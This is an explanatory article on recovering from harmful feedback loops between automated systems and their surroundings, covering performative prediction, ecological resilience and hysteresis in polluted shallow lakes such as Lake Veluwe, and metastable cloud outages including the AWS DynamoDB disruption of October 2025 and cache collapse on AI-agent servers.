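# Recovering from harmful feedback loops between AI systems and society or ecosystems

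## Feedback loops, rollback and recovery

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change its surroundings and those changes affect its later outputs. Recommender systems, the programs that pick which products or songs an online service shows each customer, are an everyday example. The service puts a few items at the top of the page, and customers buy them partly because they are there. The service then retrains its model on the sales records and ranks the same items high again. The evidence for that ranking now looks stronger, although the earlier ranking caused some of the sales.

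Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this cycle using Amazon purchase records and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Simulated customers took some items from the recommended list and chose the rest themselves, and the model retrained at regular intervals. Within each run, the variety each person consumed shrank over time, under every type of recommender tested. Runs in which customers relied more on recommendations could still end with more variety per person than runs in which they relied on them less, so comparing only the end results would miss the decline.

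When a loop like this does harm, the operator can reinstall the old model, but that does not reverse the changes the loop has already caused. Customers may have formed new habits, some sellers may have given up, and the sales records contain purchases that the old ranking would never have produced. Repairing these effects is a separate job, and no established protocol exists for it.

### How loops grow, settle and persist

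A feedback loop is reinforcing when each round enlarges the effect and balancing when each round counteracts it. Hardt (2026) gives an example of each in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The loop is reinforcing when users click on what a model ranks high, and balancing when drivers who trust a traffic forecast jam the recommended route.

Hardt's simplest model covers both cases with one equation. The time people spend on a video equals the time its quality alone would hold them, plus β times the watch time the platform last predicted, since a high prediction gets the video a prominent place. Suppose quality alone would hold people for 10 minutes and β is 0.5. A platform that starts from a prediction of zero and keeps retraining will predict 10 minutes, then 15, then 17.5, and eventually settle at 20. If β is −0.5, as it might be for traffic, the predictions run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle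 at about 6.7. If β is 1 or more, they grow without limit unless engineers penalise large predictions (regularisation). Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle however strong the loop is.

A reinforcing loop can therefore settle at an exaggerated level instead of growing without limit. If β is the same for every video, the exaggeration doesn't affect the ranking, because every prediction doubles. But the ranking can be distorted when β varies between videos. A 12-minute video with a β of 0.2 settles at 15 minutes and ranks below the 10-minute video that settled at 20.

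A harmful loop starts with a trigger, such as a faulty update or a surge in demand. The sustaining effect is the mechanism that keeps the loop going after the trigger is gone. If a one-week promotion pushes a poor product to the top of a shop's page, the promotion is the trigger. Retraining on that week's sales is the sustaining effect, because it can keep the product at the top after the promotion ends. Computer engineers use the term "metastable failure" for an overload or similar failure that continues after its trigger is gone.

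### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of feedback loops that run through a predictive model. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Banks and platforms usually respond to such shifts by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is well behaved, repeated retraining leads to a performatively stable model. Such a model is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so retraining it again produces the same model.

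A stable model can still have high prediction error, which is the theory's own measure of quality. Another model, once in use, might have led to data that it could predict better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges on the model with the largest error of all, when each model is measured on the data it brings about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that reach the operator never contradict the model.

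A model can also cause harm while its predictions remain accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it treats only the patients with the best outlook. These patients gain little, because slow-growing tumours respond less well to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours would have gained most, but they go untreated and die sooner, as predicted. The model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as it did before the hospital used it, so staff who monitored only its accuracy would consider it a success.

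A feedback loop can also settle into a bad state from an unbiased start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender with two groups of users in which the loop settled with one group making up 8.9 percent of the platform's users, although that group was not under-represented at the start.

The original theory, by Perdomo and colleagues, assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Under that assumption, reinstalling the old model is enough for recovery, because the old data return with it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) dropped the assumption in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* and let a population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend on every model deployed so far. Past models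 affect people, institutions and ecosystems in roughly this way, so the old model may face different conditions when it is reinstalled.

### Undoing the software and undoing its effects

Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version or configuration. Withdrawal means taking a system or model out of service, ideally with a fallback, which is the older system, manual procedure or human skill that does the work while the AI system is off. Recovery means bringing the affected people, institutions or ecosystem back to an acceptable condition. It can require more than rollback because some changes outside the system remain after rollback or withdrawal. These lasting effects include altered records, habits, skills, debts and fish stocks.

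How much an operator can undo depends on what the system has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) show this in *Revisable by Design* for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment services. An agent's working memory is data, so its operator can always cut it back to an earlier point, but the agent's effects on the world are not always reversible. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and deleting a newly created file exactly reverses its creation. A sent email or a booked ticket has no exact inverse and needs a compensating action that offsets its effect, such as sending a correction or paying a fee to cancel. There may be no practical remedy for a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data. Zhai and colleagues argue that the difficulty of undoing an action comes from the action itself, so a more capable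 agent cannot reduce it afterwards.

Their scheme classifies single actions, so it is harder to apply to feedback loops. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that when AI systems operate under continuous feedback, harm usually builds up through repeated steps that each complied with policy, rather than coming from one wrong decision. For example, after a year of slightly skewed rankings, there is no single action to correct.

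Two older traditions have dealt with recovery for decades. One is reliability engineering, which includes designing services to recover from failure. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) assumed that hardware, software and people will all fail, and urged designers to put their effort into repair. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, calls such faults "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". The project page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* defines availability as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is up about 99 percent of the time. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures raises this to about 99.5 percent. Engineers therefore use saved checkpoints, quick rollback and circuit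 breakers, which automatically pause activity when it crosses a measured limit.

The same engineers recognize that rollback has limits. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* uses the term "outside world" for the input and output devices that cannot roll back. A bank can restore its computers to their state at noon, but this does not return the cash that a machine paid out at 12:05. Reliability engineers treat the outside world as a boundary condition, but most of the damage from a harmful feedback loop lies there.

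### Two meanings of resilience

The other tradition comes from ecology, which studies the outside world itself. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience, which ecologists had tended to treat as one property. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts.

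*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of resilience, and its names for them are still used. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. Ecological resilience only makes sense if there are alternative stable states, meaning two or more conditions in which a system can persist under the same external circumstances. If the system is a ball in a valley, with another valley over the ridge, engineering resilience is how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and ecological resilience is how hard a push it can take without going over the ridge.

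The idea also applies outside ecosystems. *Ecological resilience* (US Geological Survey, 2016) gives the example of a thriving city that shifts into a poverty trap.

The two properties can conflict, and Holling's best illustration is the dry grassland of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds grazed it in intense bursts, with periods of recovery in between. The bursts held back the lush grasses that animals prefer and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses grow, so the land kept both. Ranchers replaced this pattern with constant grazing by a moderate number of cattle. Production became steadier and, for a while, higher. But the lush grasses now had a permanent advantage and the drought-resistant ones dwindled, until woody shrubs could take over after a drought that the old grassland would have survived. Insecticide had a similar effect in the forests of eastern Canada in the 1950s and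 1960s. It protected the pulp and paper industry from the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the trees, but left the forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system "inevitably" reduces its resilience. This strong claim rests on case studies of managed ecosystems and a comparison of body temperatures. Land animals that do not regulate their body temperature survive across a range of about 40 degrees centigrade, while birds and mammals survive across about 20. This is not evidence about software or government offices, but it does give a reason to be wary of using a short recovery time as the only measure of success. A service can recover quickly from every small fault while the people around it lose the means to cope with a large one.

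### Hysteresis

Once a system has crossed into another state, undoing the last small change may not bring it back. This is called hysteresis, and it means that the conditions needed to return to an earlier state differ from those at which the state was lost. Managers who want the old state back may have to reduce the pressure far below the level at which the system changed, or intervene directly. Holling warned in 1996 that even these measures might not work.

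*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI tools can erode human skill. In the model, workers maintain their ability to handle unfamiliar problems by diagnosing and experimenting for themselves. An AI tool that supplies the answer before they try takes away some of that practice. If the skill falls below a threshold, it keeps falling even after use of the tool returns to its original level, because too few mentors, routines and people with a basic grounding remain to rebuild it. Recovery then requires deliberate retraining or protected practice.

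The conclusion depends on the premise that skill becomes disproportionately harder to rebuild as less of it remains. Battu states explicitly that recovery is smooth under the opposite premise. The model's result also reverses for AI tools that prompt people to explore more. The model is not based on measurements, so finding out whether a given profession has such a threshold requires observation.

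### What "recovered" means

Recovery needs a baseline, and the condition before the system arrived is often a poor choice. The hypothetical cancer hospital adopted its model because doctors had been over-treating dying patients. Rolling the model back would end the harm it caused but bring back the over-treatment.

The earlier condition may also be impossible to measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data gathered under one model do not generally show how another would have performed in use. Even good data can be misleading without a record of earlier practice. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, suppose doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and after deployment the model gets better at distinguishing patients who do well from those who do badly. This improvement means the model has done harm if the hospital used to treat everyone,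 but it is a sign of benefit if the hospital used to treat no one.

Even a perfect record of earlier conditions would not be enough to judge recovery, because the surroundings would have changed anyway. Holling called ecosystems "moving targets" and thought that even undisturbed ones are probably always in transition. It is fairer to compare present conditions with what they would be if the system had never run. Estimating that requires a similar group, town or lake that the system did not affect, and there is none if the system was deployed everywhere at once.

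The remaining option is a standard that does not depend on the past. Basir's framework defines an admissible region from fixed social and legal commitments and judges a system by whether it stays inside that region. Defining recovery as a return to an "acceptable" condition is a similar approach, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the operator who must pay for the repair has an incentive to prefer a low standard. A claim of recovery therefore means little unless it specifies the baseline and who chose it.

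### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow range from a lake to a welfare agency, and the same five questions apply to each:

1. What was the loop?
2. What kept it going?
3. How did people stop it?
4. What lasted afterwards?
5. What did the repair take?

Some of the cases involve much simpler automation than today's AI, and the lake involves none. These cases are useful because researchers and public bodies have documented the recovery more fully, sometimes over decades. The record for AI systems often stops when somebody switched the system off.

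## Restoring polluted shallow lakes

Ecologists have followed the collapse and repair of some shallow lakes for more than 30 years. Sewage and farm runoff turn a clear lake murky, and the lake often stays murky after the pollution falls back to its earlier level.

### How a clear lake turns murky

An unpolluted shallow lake usually has clear water and a bottom covered in plants, and the plants help to keep the water clear. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place and shelter water fleas, tiny animals that eat algae, from the fish that hunt them. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, explain how this arrangement breaks down:

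1. Phosphorus and nitrogen flow in and feed the algae. The plants compensate for a while, so the water hardly changes.
2. Past a critical level the algae block so much light that the plants die.
3. Wind now stirs up the bare sediment. Bottom-feeding fish such as bream and carp stir up more as they dig for food.
4. Fish eat the unsheltered water fleas, so the algae multiply further.
5. The murky water keeps new plants from growing.

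The last three steps are the sustaining effect, and they can continue after the inflow of nutrients drops.

The trigger for a lake's collapse is often more dramatic than the pollution. In 1947, a hurricane wiped out the plants in Lake Apopka, Florida, and probably caused its water quality to collapse. Scheffer and colleagues argue that decades of change in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable, and that people tend to blame the storm because the earlier loss of resilience is invisible.

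### A model with two tipping points

Scheffer and colleagues also give a minimal model of such a lake. With its constants set to convenient values, it reads

dx/dt = a − bx + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the amount of nutrient suspended in the water as algae, which makes the water murky, a is the input of nutrients from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses them. The last term is the lake's own recycling of nutrients, for example from disturbed sediment. It works almost like a switch, rising from 0.004 when x is 0.5 to 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.96 when x is 1.5. All quantities are in arbitrary units.

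When b = 1 and the input a rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until a passes about 0.66, with x rising gradually to 0.77. Then the clear state disappears and x rises to 1.64. Lowering a back to 0.65 or 0.5 does not clear the water, because recycling now replaces most of what the lake loses. The lake clears only when a falls below about 0.39, and x then drops from 1.20 to 0.39. Between 0.39 and 0.66, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history.

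Now suppose the lake loses nutrients more slowly, with b = 0.6. It turns murky at a lower input, when a passes about 0.37. The point of return is a = −0.11, which no lake can reach because an input cannot be negative. Even if all pollution stops, x settles at 1.63 and stays there unless something pushes it below about 1.08.

The model has no hysteresis if b is above about 2.03, because losses then outpace recycling at every level and the lake responds smoothly in both directions. Scheffer and colleagues note that deeper lakes may behave this way.

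The model also shows how a lake can become fragile while it still looks healthy. The table describes the clear lake with b = 1 as the input rises. The dividing line is the value of x above which the lake turns murky by itself, so its distance from the clear level measures ecological resilience. The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by about 63 percent.

| Input a | Clear level of x | Dividing line | Push needed to tip the lake | Recovery time |
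|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.9 |

Between the first row and the last, x rises by 0.31, but the push that would tip the lake shrinks by 85 percent.

### Three levers

Managers can change three things in the equation. They can cut the input a, for instance by treating sewage, or speed up the loss b, for instance by flushing the lake with cleaner water. They can also reduce x directly, which in practice often means removing fish. Scheffer and colleagues call a large, temporary fish removal "shock therapy".

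Restoring a lake by reducing the input alone can require very deep cuts, as the example with b = 0.6 shows. Faster loss can make such deep cuts unnecessary. If managers raise b from 0.6 to 1 in a murky lake with a = 0.3, the same input is now below the point of return (0.39), so the lake clears. They can then let b fall back to 0.6, because x is low enough for the lake to stay clear.

How far managers must reduce x directly also depends on the input, a. With b = 0.6 and a = 0.3, they have to cut x from 2.16 to below 0.85, a reduction of about 60 percent. With no input, a reduction of about a third is enough. If a is 0.4, the lake has no clear state, so it turns murky again however far they cut x.

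*Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) gives similar advice based on PCLake, a much more detailed lake model. It recommends changing the food web to force a switch when the phosphorus input is well within the range between the two tipping points. Another option is to change the lake's physical layout or water flow.

### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands went through the whole cycle, and people used all three levers there. The lake covers 3,050 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs its history from more than 30 years of monitoring.

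The lake formed in 1957, when land reclamation cut it off from a larger one. At first it was clear, with meadows of stonewort, a plant-like alga that grows on the bottom. Sewage works and streams from farmland then loaded it with phosphorus. By 1969 the phosphorus concentration was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, but some stonewort was still growing. The stonewort disappeared soon afterwards, and dense blooms of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) persisted all year round.

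In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus input from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake each winter with cleaner water from the neighbouring polder. Phosphorus and algae quickly fell to about a quarter of their peaks. But the water stayed murky, because years of pollution had left a layer of loose material on the bottom, and wind and bream kept stirring it up.

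Several icy winters in the mid-1980s helped end the dominance of the cyanobacteria. Stonewort returned to the shallowest parts around 1990, once phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, less than half the level at which the plant had disappeared. For several years the water was clear above the stonewort beds and murky in the deeper parts of the lake.

The last step followed a decline in bream. From 1993 to 1998 commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms per hectare each year, and the stock fell from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stonewort spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter algae from the water, came back in large numbers. The whole lake was clear from 1996, 17 years after the big cut in phosphorus. Dredging and record rainfall clouded the water in 2002, but it was clear again the next year.

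Ibelings and colleagues could not separate the causes of the recovery, because the cut in phosphorus, the flushing, the cold winters and the fishing overlapped, and there was no comparable lake without the fishing. They think stonewort would probably not have reached the deepest parts without the removal of bream, but they say field data cannot prove it. They also had to estimate the stonewort cover of the early 1960s from counts of the birds that eat it. The difference between 0.20 and 0.10 is more certain, since it is based on measurements from 1969 onwards.

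### How long fish removal lasts

In most lakes, the effects of fish removal have worn off. *Lake restoration*, a review of more than 70 projects in Denmark and the Netherlands, found strong early improvements, with the best results four to six years after fish removal began. Long-term data existed for only a few lakes, and most of these were murky again within ten years. The Danish Centre for Environment and Energy (DCE) reports the same pattern and recommends repeating the removal, though later rounds can be smaller. It found little or no effect on water chemistry where crews removed less than 200 kilograms of fish per hectare within three years. The fishery on Lake Veluwe removed only about 90 kilograms per hectare in three years, but by then phosphorus was low and stonewort was already returning.

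It is hard to predict which lakes will respond to fish removal. The systematic review *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish* (2015) found that it worked best in fairly small lakes with high phosphorus levels where the water is replaced quickly, and that more thorough removal worked better. The review also found successes and failures under a wide range of conditions, and it did not support the earlier view that the method works better in shallow lakes than in deep ones. In Minnesota, early results in MAISRC's *Evaluating lake responses to carp management*, updated in May 2026, suggest that a lake's characteristics may matter more than how much carp crews remove.

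Lake Wingra in Wisconsin is an encouraging exception. According to *Long-Term Stability of Macrophyte Dominance Triggered by Common Carp Removal*, a single removal of carp in the winter of 2008 kept the lake clear through 2024, the last year of data. On average, observers could see 64 percent deeper into the water in summer, and nutrient concentrations fell by 24 to 34 percent. But fast-growing invasive plants and stringy algae now fill much of the lake, which can make it less useful to people, so whether it has recovered depends on which earlier state it is compared with.

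One reason lakes relapse is that mud that absorbed phosphorus for decades can release it for years after the sewage stops, so the lake's total supply falls by less than the inflow does. Lake Veluwe largely avoided this problem because of the flushing and because water seeped out into the polder. The problem is worse in Lake Mendota, a deeper lake near Wingra. A modelling study found that cutting nutrients there would improve clarity and algae within years, but that oxygen in the deep water would take decades to improve. A manager who measured only clarity would therefore declare the lake recovered far too early.

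### Warning signs and their errors

Since repair is so slow, ecologists would like to know when a lake is close to tipping. The most studied method uses recovery times. As the table above shows, the lake takes longer to recover from a small shock, such as a storm, as the input approaches 0.66. Ecologists can detect this slowing in ordinary monitoring data, without measuring each recovery separately. Each measurement becomes more similar to the previous one (rising autocorrelation), and the measurements vary more widely because the effects of successive shocks add up (rising variance).

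The method has worked in the field at least once, in an experiment on a whole lake in Michigan (reviewed in Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*). Ecologists gradually added predatory fish to the lake, and the warning signs appeared more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

The review also explains why the signs can mislead. Recovery can slow before a smooth and reversible change, which produces a false alarm. A sudden shock can tip a lake that is still some way from the tipping point, possibly without warning. A lake can also tip without warning if conditions change faster than it can adjust.

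Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four common early-warning indicators on records from five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting changes. Some indicators gave several years' warning, but different indicators often gave conflicting results. Choosing what to measure also required knowing in advance what would drive the change.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran a larger test on plankton records from nine lakes. They included records with no tipping point, which earlier studies had mostly left out, and gave each method the data processing that favoured it. The best group of methods classified yearly records correctly about 71 percent of the time, but the uncertainty range (47 to 87 percent) includes chance. In monthly data, a machine-learning model called EWSNet detected 92 percent of the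 transitions but correctly classified only 20 percent of the records without one. When its input data were rescaled, it correctly classified 77 percent of the records without a transition but detected only 12 percent of the transitions.

At the first setting, EWSNet raises too many false alarms to be much help in choosing which lakes to treat. If 10 lakes out of 100 were about to tip, it would flag about 9 of them, along with 72 of the 90 that were not. An agency that could afford to treat all 81 could treat most of its lakes without a warning.

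### Do lakes really have two stable states?

Ecologists long treated shallow lakes as the best example of alternative stable states, but the claim is now in serious dispute.

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues analysed 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America. They compared single years with averages over as many as five years, because averaging should remove year-to-year noise. The averaged lakes fell along a single line, not into the two groups that two stable states should have produced. Nutrients accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, the pigment that ecologists use to measure algae. Sediment records from three lakes also showed decades of gradual biological change before the plants disappeared. Graeber, another member of the team, concluded in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a lake in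 the long term and that only a lasting reduction in nutrients can.

O'Brien and colleagues also found few tipping points of the kind the theory describes. Of 18 plankton records, two from each lake, they classified four as such transitions and called even these a best guess. No lake had such a transition in both its plant plankton and its animal plankton.

Other recent work supports the theory. In *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied nine lakes in Yunnan, China, and multiplied turbidity by water depth to estimate how dark the bottom was. Plants collapsed when this figure passed about 82 and recovered only when it was below about 10. In an experiment reported in *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds*, a few key species kept artificial ponds in a second, nutrient-rich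 state.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 902-lake analysis used chlorophyll, which fell promptly in Lake Veluwe after 1979, much as Davidson and colleagues would expect. But sediment kept the water murky, so a study of algae alone would have missed most of the delay. The analysis also had five-year averages for only 27 lakes in the middle range of nutrients, where the theory predicts two states.

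But a lake with only one stable state could also recover later, and at a lower phosphorus level, than it collapsed, because plants need years to spread and build up a store of seeds or spores, and old fish live on for years. To distinguish this delay from a second stable state, someone would have to hold the nutrients steady between the two thresholds and see whether the lake eventually cleared. Few records come close to this. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, found some of the expected signs of a tipping point but needed a longer record to test for hysteresis.

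A simple delay less easily explains the sharp boundaries between clear and murky water in Lake Veluwe, or the 17 clear years in Lake Wingra after a single carp removal. But these are only two lakes, and most others with long records relapsed. Scheffer (1993), an early statement of the theory, cited the dramatic results of fish removal as support but cautioned that the real test would be whether the water stayed clear.

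For a lake manager, the dispute mainly affects how much to expect from a single intervention. Both sides want lower nutrient inputs. If there are two stable states, one large fish removal can complete the recovery once the input is low enough. If there is only one, fish removal may speed up the recovery, but the nutrient level determines the lake's eventual state.

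## Cloud outages that outlast their cause

Computer services can get stuck in a bad state much as lakes do, but engineers usually restore them within hours. Engineers can also test why a service stays stuck by running it twice, once with a disturbance and once without, which nobody could do with Lake Veluwe.

### The retry loop

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief network fault cuts it off from its clients, the programs that depend on it. The clients follow the common rule of resending any request that isn't answered in time. When the connection returns, the database receives 280 new requests a second plus 280 retries, or 560 in all. The queue grows until every request waits so long that its client gives up and resends it. These retries keep the load at 560 after the fault is over, and the database runs at full speed, mostly answering requests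 that clients have stopped waiting for.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for outages that outlast their cause. The network fault is the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect.

A service is safe from such failures if its load is low enough. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calculates the safe load by dividing the service's normal capacity by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work. With one retry per request, the factor is 2, so the safe load is 150 requests a second. Between 150 and 300, the database works normally until a large enough trigger overloads it. It then recovers only if new requests fall below 150 a second, although it handled 280 before the trigger. This is the same hysteresis as in a lake. Allowing two retries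 lowers the safe load to 100, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

Operators run services above the safe load on purpose, because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache handles 90 percent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

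### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, which made 22 cases from 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

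Engineers often began by undoing the trigger, such as by rolling back a faulty configuration. That is enough if they act before the loop takes hold. Once it has, they also have to reduce the load or add capacity, and in more than 55 percent of cases they reduced the load directly. This figure may be too high, because Huang and colleagues searched the reports for load reduction as one sign of a metastable failure. Some reports were also so vague that a sustaining effect was plausible but not confirmed.

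The Twitter case shows how hard it can be to judge how much load to cut. During a load test on a busy day, long queues filled a service's memory. The service then spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed its work and lengthened the queues. Engineers cut the load three times before the success rate stopped falling, and the rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

Lists of outages usually give only the triggers. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. These causes explain why the outages started but may not explain how long they lasted.

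### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power that many other companies use to run their products. On the night of 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region failed. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the failure and the repair. All times here are Pacific.

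The trigger was a fault in the automation around DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, install the lists. At 11:48 PM they got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor was running unusually late and was still installing an old list.
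2. A second Enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The first Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. Before it started, it had checked that its list was newer than the one installed at that time, but by now the check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. DynamoDB's main DNS record for the region was left empty.

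The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could install another list. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and finished restoring the records at 2:25 AM.

Customers' existing servers had kept running, but customers still could not start new ones. AWS needs a current lease on a physical machine to place a new server on it. A lease manager renews each lease every few minutes, using a check that depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM. At 2:25 AM the manager began to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added new work to the queue, as in the earlier retry loop with database requests. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

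AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several fixes, and at 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected lease-manager hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, so renewals could finish in time. By 5:28 AM every machine had a lease.

Many new servers still had no working network connection, because another program had a backlog of configuration changes to send. The program cleared the backlog at 10:36 AM. Engineers began relaxing the limits on customers' requests at 11:23 AM, and server launches were fully back to normal at 1:50 PM.

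| Period | Length | Main obstacle to launching servers |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM to 2:25 AM | 2 h 37 min | Empty DNS record |
| 2:25 to 5:28 AM | 3 h 3 min | Loop in the lease manager |
| 5:28 to 10:36 AM | 5 h 8 min | Backlog of network changes |
| 10:36 AM to 1:50 PM | 3 h 14 min | Remaining limits on requests |

Recovery therefore took more than four times as long as the original fault. The loop accounts for only about three of those eleven and a half hours. Most of the rest was spent clearing the backlog and carefully lifting the limits, which had been causing some customers' requests to fail.

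The backlog also started a second loop, in the load balancers that spread traffic across servers. An automatic health check tested new servers before their network connections were ready, removed them as faulty, then put them back when the next test succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results, which triggered another safety rule that took whole groups of working servers out of service. Engineers switched off that rule at 9:36 AM, which brought the healthy servers back, and switched it on again at 2:09 PM.

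Some clusters in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, took longer to recover because the service had tried to replace servers while launches were failing. Operators did not finish repairing them until 4:05 AM on 21 October. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It promised to test the lease manager's recovery regularly and to limit incoming work in its network system according to queue length.

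### What each recovery tool does

Engineers have several standard tools, and each acts on a different part of the loop.

| Tool | What engineers do | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Install a change on a few machines first | Keeps a faulty change from becoming a large trigger |
| Rollback | Reinstall the earlier version | Removes the trigger but can leave the loop running |
| Load shedding | Refuse or drop some requests | Brings the load below the point of return |
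| Retry limits | Cap repeated requests or space them out | Reduce the extra work that each failure creates |
| Circuit breaker | Make clients stop calling a failing service for a while | Cuts the link between failures and extra load |
| Restart from a known state | Clear queues and memory | Removes the backlog that sustains the loop |
| Gradual readmission | Let traffic back in steps | Keeps the returning traffic from becoming a new trigger |

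In the database example, cutting new requests from 280 to 200 a second would not help, because retries would double them to 400, above the capacity of 300. Turning off retries would work without refusing any new requests, since 280 is within capacity. Circuit breakers similarly reduce traffic between programs. But automatic protection also needs limits. The health checks at AWS removed working servers when capacity was already short, and AWS now plans to cap how much capacity they can remove.

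Load shedding can also target the wrong work, as experiments on servers for AI agents show. An agent sends its whole conversation back to the language model at every step. To save time, the server keeps the processed conversation in memory and processes only the new part. If the server has lost the earlier part, it must process everything again. In the middle of a typical session, that takes about 2 seconds instead of 0.15. A burst of sessions can fill the memory, so that the server loses each processed conversation before the agent's next step. Every step then takes longer, so more sessions overlap and the memory stays full.

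Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, tested whether a system can stay stuck after a burst of traffic ends. They compared pairs of runs with identical traffic, except for a five-minute burst added to one run in each pair. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst got stuck, and it stayed stuck until the experiment ended 70 minutes later. In two pairs both runs got stuck, and in one pair neither did. When they turned off the memory of earlier conversations, a burst left only a backlog to work through. These results are much stronger evidence of a sustaining effect than an incident report would be.

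They then compared remedies on seven sets of traffic that had caused a collapse. Refusing new sessions rescued one of the seven runs, because the sessions already inside kept pushing each other out of memory. Suspending some of those sessions rescued all seven within about six minutes. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the rescue began still took a median of about 12 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed.

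Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, found the same loop on a different kind of server. Doubling the traffic for ten minutes cut useful output by about 88 percent over the following hour. Before the surge, the server had been using only a twelfth of its input-reading capacity, so the usual gauges gave little warning. In another test, ending all the sessions left over from a burst restored service within two minutes. When the researchers let those sessions finish on their own, ordinary sessions kept piling up even after the last burst session had ended.

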